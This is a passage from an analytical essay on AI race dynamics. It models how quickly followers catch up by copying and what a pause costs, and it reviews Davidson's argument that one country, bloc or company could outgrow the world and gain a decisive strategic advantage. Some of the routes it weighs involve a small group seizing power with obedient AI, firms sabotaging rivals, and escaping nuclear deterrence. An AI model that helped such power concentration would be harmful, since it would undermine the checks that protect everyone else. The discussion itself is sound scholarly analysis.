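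| Assumed lead | Follower's progress that comes from copying | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 24% a month |
| 6 months | 80% | 13% a month |
| 8 months | 58% | 7% a month |

A difference of two months in either direction makes the highest value of δ more than three times the lowest. If Gan's 10.6% a month is right, copying alone would halve a gap in six and a half months, compared with three years at the rate implied by Mansfield's study of imitation. At Gan's rate and with a feedback exponent of 1.4, a small lead would compound only if the leader's output doubled at least every 2.6 months.

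### What a pause costs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In Gan's main case, a six-month lead allows a complete halt of twelve months. Amodei's limit is about right if the follower mostly does its own research, but too generous if the follower also has as much compute as the leader.

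OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, which is as close as any leader has come to Gan's experiment. Chinese developers did not visibly narrow the gap afterwards. Kimi K3 fell in the rankings between July and September, and by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index against 65 for the leader, according to Tom's Hardware. But a leader can still advance during a partial pause, and models released soon after one may have finished most of their training before it, so any harm to the leader's position could take months to appear in public scores.

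In the simple version of Gan's model, if the leader halted completely for one month, its six-month lead would shrink to 5.1 months. The follower would then grow more slowly because it had less to copy, and the leader would regain half of the lost ground about five months after returning to its old speed. If the follower copied nothing, the loss would be permanent, so the leader loses less from a short pause when the follower depends on copying.

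A pause matters more when a rival is close behind. Google's two spells at the top of Epoch AI's index lasted 23 days and two weeks, so a month's halt could easily determine which American company is first while barely affecting the US lead over China.

### Whether controls have slowed copying

Even a large fall in δ would be hard to detect at first. Suppose that secrecy and defences against distillation suddenly halved δ in the simple model, while the leader kept its usual speed. The lag would eventually double from six months to twelve, but it would be only 7.1 months after one quarter and 9.3 after a year. The 1.1-month rise in the first quarter is smaller than the difference between Epoch AI's lenient and strict tests.

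Measurements so far disagree on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, although export controls were in force and closed developers were keeping more of their methods secret. Epoch AI's general index shows a slightly wider one. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the lag of open models, estimated at three to six months in September, might grow to nine, citing tighter American rules on renting chips abroad, a reported delay to Zhipu's releases, and the new defences against distillation. Those changes came close together, and Artificial Analysis also revised its index in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' standing, so the scores can't show which of them mattered.

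Export controls would mainly slow the follower's own research and, judging by Gan's full model, would lengthen catch-up time modestly. In the model, cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving δ lengthens it to 14.9. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies had not changed much, but thought it might widen as new American data centres opened.

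Differences between skills may be more informative than changes over time. If distillation matters, followers should do worst at skills where leading models refuse to answer, such as cyberattacks, because there is less to learn from. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind at exploiting software flaws despite its strong general results, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. The evidence is thin, since CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A follower could also be weak at cyberattacks because it used its limited compute on skills that more customers want.

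## Whether a leader in AI could outgrow everyone else

A lead of a few months in AI has little effect on a country's share of world output while economies grow by a few per cent a year, but it could matter much more if AI made growth accelerate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could end up producing almost everything without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He sees this as a possible route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological or other lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Davidson calls the essay speculative and its conclusions tentative.

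### From replaceable labour to accelerating growth

Davidson assumes that AI and robots will eventually replace human mental and physical labour. A country can already use its output to build more machines, but not to create more workers. Once machines can do people's work, it could use its output to add labour, which would produce more output. He argues that this feedback loop, together with existing ones such as research, would make growth superexponential. He also assumes that the larger economy would then grow faster in percentage terms. If both assumptions hold, a country with a modest initial lead would eventually produce nearly all of the world's output.

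Using machines to do people's jobs isn't enough by itself to make growth explosive. Suppose output is Y = A·K, where K is the stock of machines, including those that replace workers, and A is output per unit of K. If A is constant and a country reinvests a fixed share of its output, it grows exponentially, and two countries growing at the same rate keep the same ratio of output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if A also rises with output, as Y^ω with ω above 0. For ω between 0 and 1, the feedback exponent p is 1 + ω. Replacing workers with machines therefore brings p to 1, where growth is exponential, and technology that improves with output raises it above 1.

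Davidson illustrates the argument with a hyperbolic equation,

Y = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output. This is the growth law with p = 2, because each country's percentage growth rate is k·Y. Suppose the leader starts at 1.5 and the follower at 1, and k is 0.02, so that they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio lead | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
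| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 20 | 3.75 | 1.7 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 | 86% |
| 33 | 150 | 2.9 | 51 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. The follower stays 16.7 years behind throughout, but the leader's growth rate has reached 30% a year by year 30. Growth doesn't have to approach infinity for this to happen. Davidson calculates that a leader with a 50% larger economy is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years are seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times the size of the follower's. But the fast growth has to last the whole 14 years, and the ratio shrinks again if growth then slows.

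The exponent of 2 is also a strong assumption. If each doubling of output raised output per machine by only 7%, ω would be 0.1 and p would be 1.1. With the same starting outputs and the same k, the ratio would be 1.54 after thirty years. It would reach 6 only after about 380 years, when the leader's output had grown almost six-million-fold. AI could shorten that time by raising k, but the leader's output would still have to grow by the same factor for the ratio to reach 6.

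### Why the leader needs more than half of the world's output

In the equation, each country is self-contained, but real countries trade. If the rest of the world trades freely, it can grow as a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it starts with an output of 1 against 3 for everyone else, and k is 0.01, its share falls from 25% to 4.5% after thirty years of separate growth. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc can outgrow the others only if it starts with more than half of world output.

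He thinks the United States might outgrow everyone else through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the country would produce a little over 70% of the total. But Britain's rise from 1% to 8% took from 1500 to 1900, and its share never came close to half.

An alliance wouldn't have to wait, since the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output. But a slim majority gives little advantage at first. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 50.5% of output reaches 99% only after the excluded countries have become about 50 times richer. If the bloc starts with 60%, those countries are only three times richer when it reaches 99%.

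No country is self-sufficient either. Advanced chips, for example, depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to recreate years of work to make such chips on its own. Davidson replies that a country might accept a large temporary loss. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have its majority. It could also negotiate better terms by threatening to stop trading, or withdraw gradually so that its output never fell.

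This reply assumes that everyone loses equally. If a leader with 60% of output lost two thirds of it while the others lost only one third, its share would drop to 43% and the others would outgrow it. Equal losses would still delay the leader. In Davidson's equation, cutting both economies to a third triples the time they need to reach any given ratio, so after a break at the start of the example, they would reach a ratio of 6 in year 90 instead of year 30. The delay is much shorter if the leader waits until growth is already fast.

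A bloc that excludes others also sets a precedent for its own division. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and prefer never to start. He offers four reasons why they might start anyway: they may accept the risk, share an ideology that no smaller group would share, use AI to make binding commitments, or belong to a single country whose government can stop a faction from leaving. He finds shared ideology and a shared government the most convincing reasons. But a national government can't hold together an alliance of independent states, and only an alliance has a majority of output today.

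### Copying as the main obstacle

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that others could copy the leader. He points to the catch-up growth of Japan and China after the Second World War, and to how much easier o1 became to reproduce once OpenAI had announced it. Buyers can also take apart any robot or chip that a country exports.

If the copying term from the earlier model is added to Davidson's equation, the lead widens only while the follower's growth rate without copying exceeds the diffusion rate δ. In the example, that growth rate starts at 2% a year, so a diffusion rate of just 2% a year is enough to keep the lead from widening at first.

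| Share of the gap that copying closes per year (δ) | Ratio lead after 30 years | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 1.4% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 23% | 1.003 | 50% |

The rate of 1.4% matches the slow historical spread of technology between countries, and 23% is roughly the rate implied by Mansfield's data on American products. At both 5% and 23%, the lead first shrinks and then widens as growth accelerates, but at 23% it doesn't start to widen until year 29, when the lead is almost gone.

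Davidson expects a lot of copying by default, because a country with abundant AI labour would still need factories, raw materials and manual workers. Most of these are abroad. An American AI system might therefore show workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have, and those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. American AI companies would compete for such contracts. If the government banned them, the companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

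The leader could keep its technology to itself only through a large, well-coordinated effort, because its own companies would profit from selling it. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to control the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could do the same to outgrow the United States and its allies. Davidson considers the overall argument fairly strong but is unsure whether copying would defeat it.

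### Secrets when AI systems do the research

Slower leaks would make that effort easier. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years would then be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been, and he argued that one power could often have defeated the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much, because people and institutions would stay the same. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, for example, but the Soviet Union still took four years longer to build its first bomb.

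Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. That may be true of research, but a country that wants to outgrow others has to use its discoveries across its economy, where they could leak more easily.

He later withdrew part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If 90% of the new ideas the leading project uses are public, faster general progress helps everyone and shortens the lead in time, as does any outside input that speeds up both competitors. The leader would have to produce a large part of all progress itself to stay years ahead.

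The point about leaks still holds after this correction, and critics of Davidson have taken it further. Once AI systems do the research, hardly anyone would know the secrets, and no human spy could join a team of AI systems in a data centre. Foreign engineers could still get hold of the products, but if they needed a year to copy one while the leader progressed at 100 times the normal speed, the leader would be a century of ordinary progress ahead by the time they finished.

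This assumes that the engineers work without comparable AI. If AI made them 50 times as fast, copying would take about a week, but the leader would make two years' worth of ordinary progress in that week. The outcome then depends on who can use the best models during the months that matter. If two leading companies compete, at least one will probably sell foreign customers a model that helps them copy. A single company that also made the products would have good reason to refuse. So spying may well decline, but more of the copying probably comes from sales and published results, which a government would have to restrict deliberately.

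### The economists' objection

Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much. Many think output depends on its scarcest inputs, or "weak links". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives this as the main reason their forecasts are so much lower than those of AI researchers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the consequences. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of costs, total output would rise by a factor of

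(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and suppose that cognitive work which AI could take over makes up a third of costs. Infinite productivity in all of it would then raise output by only about 19% (they give 18%). The result is very sensitive to σ, since a value of 0.75 would more than triple output.

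In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation also speeds up research. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti's results are preliminary, and some inputs are weak. They estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

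Permanent weak links would make a lead in AI temporary. By the same formula, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would raise output 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. The first country to reach that point would have 3.6 times its previous lead until others automated the same tasks.

The objection is weaker if the set of scarce tasks keeps shrinking. *Data-Driven Automation* finds runaway growth even though machines and workers complement each other, because machines take over more tasks as data accumulate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates AI research, where humans also keep some of the work, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that the production of goods and buildings could expand enormously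 even if slow-growing services held back measured GDP. Factories and power plants may matter more than GDP in a contest between states. Whether superexponential growth is likely therefore remains open, but it requires much more than software that can do office work.

### Output and military power

Even a leader with 99% of world output might not have a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is already far larger than Russia's or North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that this would be hard to change with AI. A government can't test a first strike on the real target, and it would need to be nearly certain of success before trying one, because a strike that destroyed 95% of 200 warheads would still leave ten.

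Davidson deliberately left military questions out of his essay. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, warns that a state could use rapid AI progress to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. It also notes that this prospect might provoke rivals to act first, and that the spread of technology could preserve existing checks on power. An economy that outgrew all others for long enough might find a way around nuclear deterrence, but it would first have to get through a period when its rivals could see this coming and still had their weapons.

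### Unclaimed resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined. Davidson treats this as a separate argument because it doesn't require superexponential growth. The outcome depends on how countries divide the resources. If each takes a share in proportion to its output, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the solar system, and its lead over the rest of the world stays at 1.5 to 1. Space increases the lead only if the division favours whoever is ahead or arrives first.

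Dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a leader produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. Once it approaches the limits of what technology can do, the others catch up. But if it has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it will still have nine times as much as everyone else combined.

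*3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives some reasons to expect a first-mover advantage. It considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which could supply the power to mine materials and build more collectors. In one scenario, the first builder's collector area grows about 80-fold in four years. To catch up at that point, a rival would need to start with 80 times the original investment, or $40 billion if the first builder had spent $500 million. Collectors closer to the Sun could also shade those behind them, which might leave room for only one owner.

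Growing 80-fold in four years means tripling every year. If two builders start with the same investment and grow at that rate until the material runs out, a one-year head start gives the leader three quarters of it, and a four-year head start gives the leader 99%. Although the growth is only exponential, the supply is finite, so the shares become fixed when it runs out. A late starter could avoid this by investing more, and $40 billion is well within reach of a large state. The figures also rest on personal estimates about machines that nobody has built. In a comment on the essay, Davidson guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that a country could gain a decisive advantage without going to space.

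### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could produce more than half of the world's output. It would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The first company to automate its research might get one by buying most of the world's AI chips while it was ahead, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. It would then control almost all cognitive labour, but it would still need factories, robots and other physical capital.

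Everyone else has about $400 trillion of physical capital, far too much for the company to buy. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has another nine months before a rival matches its AI. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. If it took a year to double, as Davidson expects soon after AI can replace human labour, it would reach only $1.7 trillion, and it would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

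Davidson later decided that his analysis had started from too early a point. The company's AI would be much better by the end of a rapid acceleration in software, so its machines might also multiply faster. Unlike a country, a company can also decide for itself which products to sell, so copying would be less of a problem. He still thinks success is unlikely, though surprisingly plausible.

A nine-month monopoly would be a large change from the present, when American developers with comparable compute overtake each other within weeks. The company would also need help from firms that control essential equipment, such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a second AI company to catch up. And it would have to acquire a larger industrial base than any country has, without its own government using its power to tax it, break it up or take it over.
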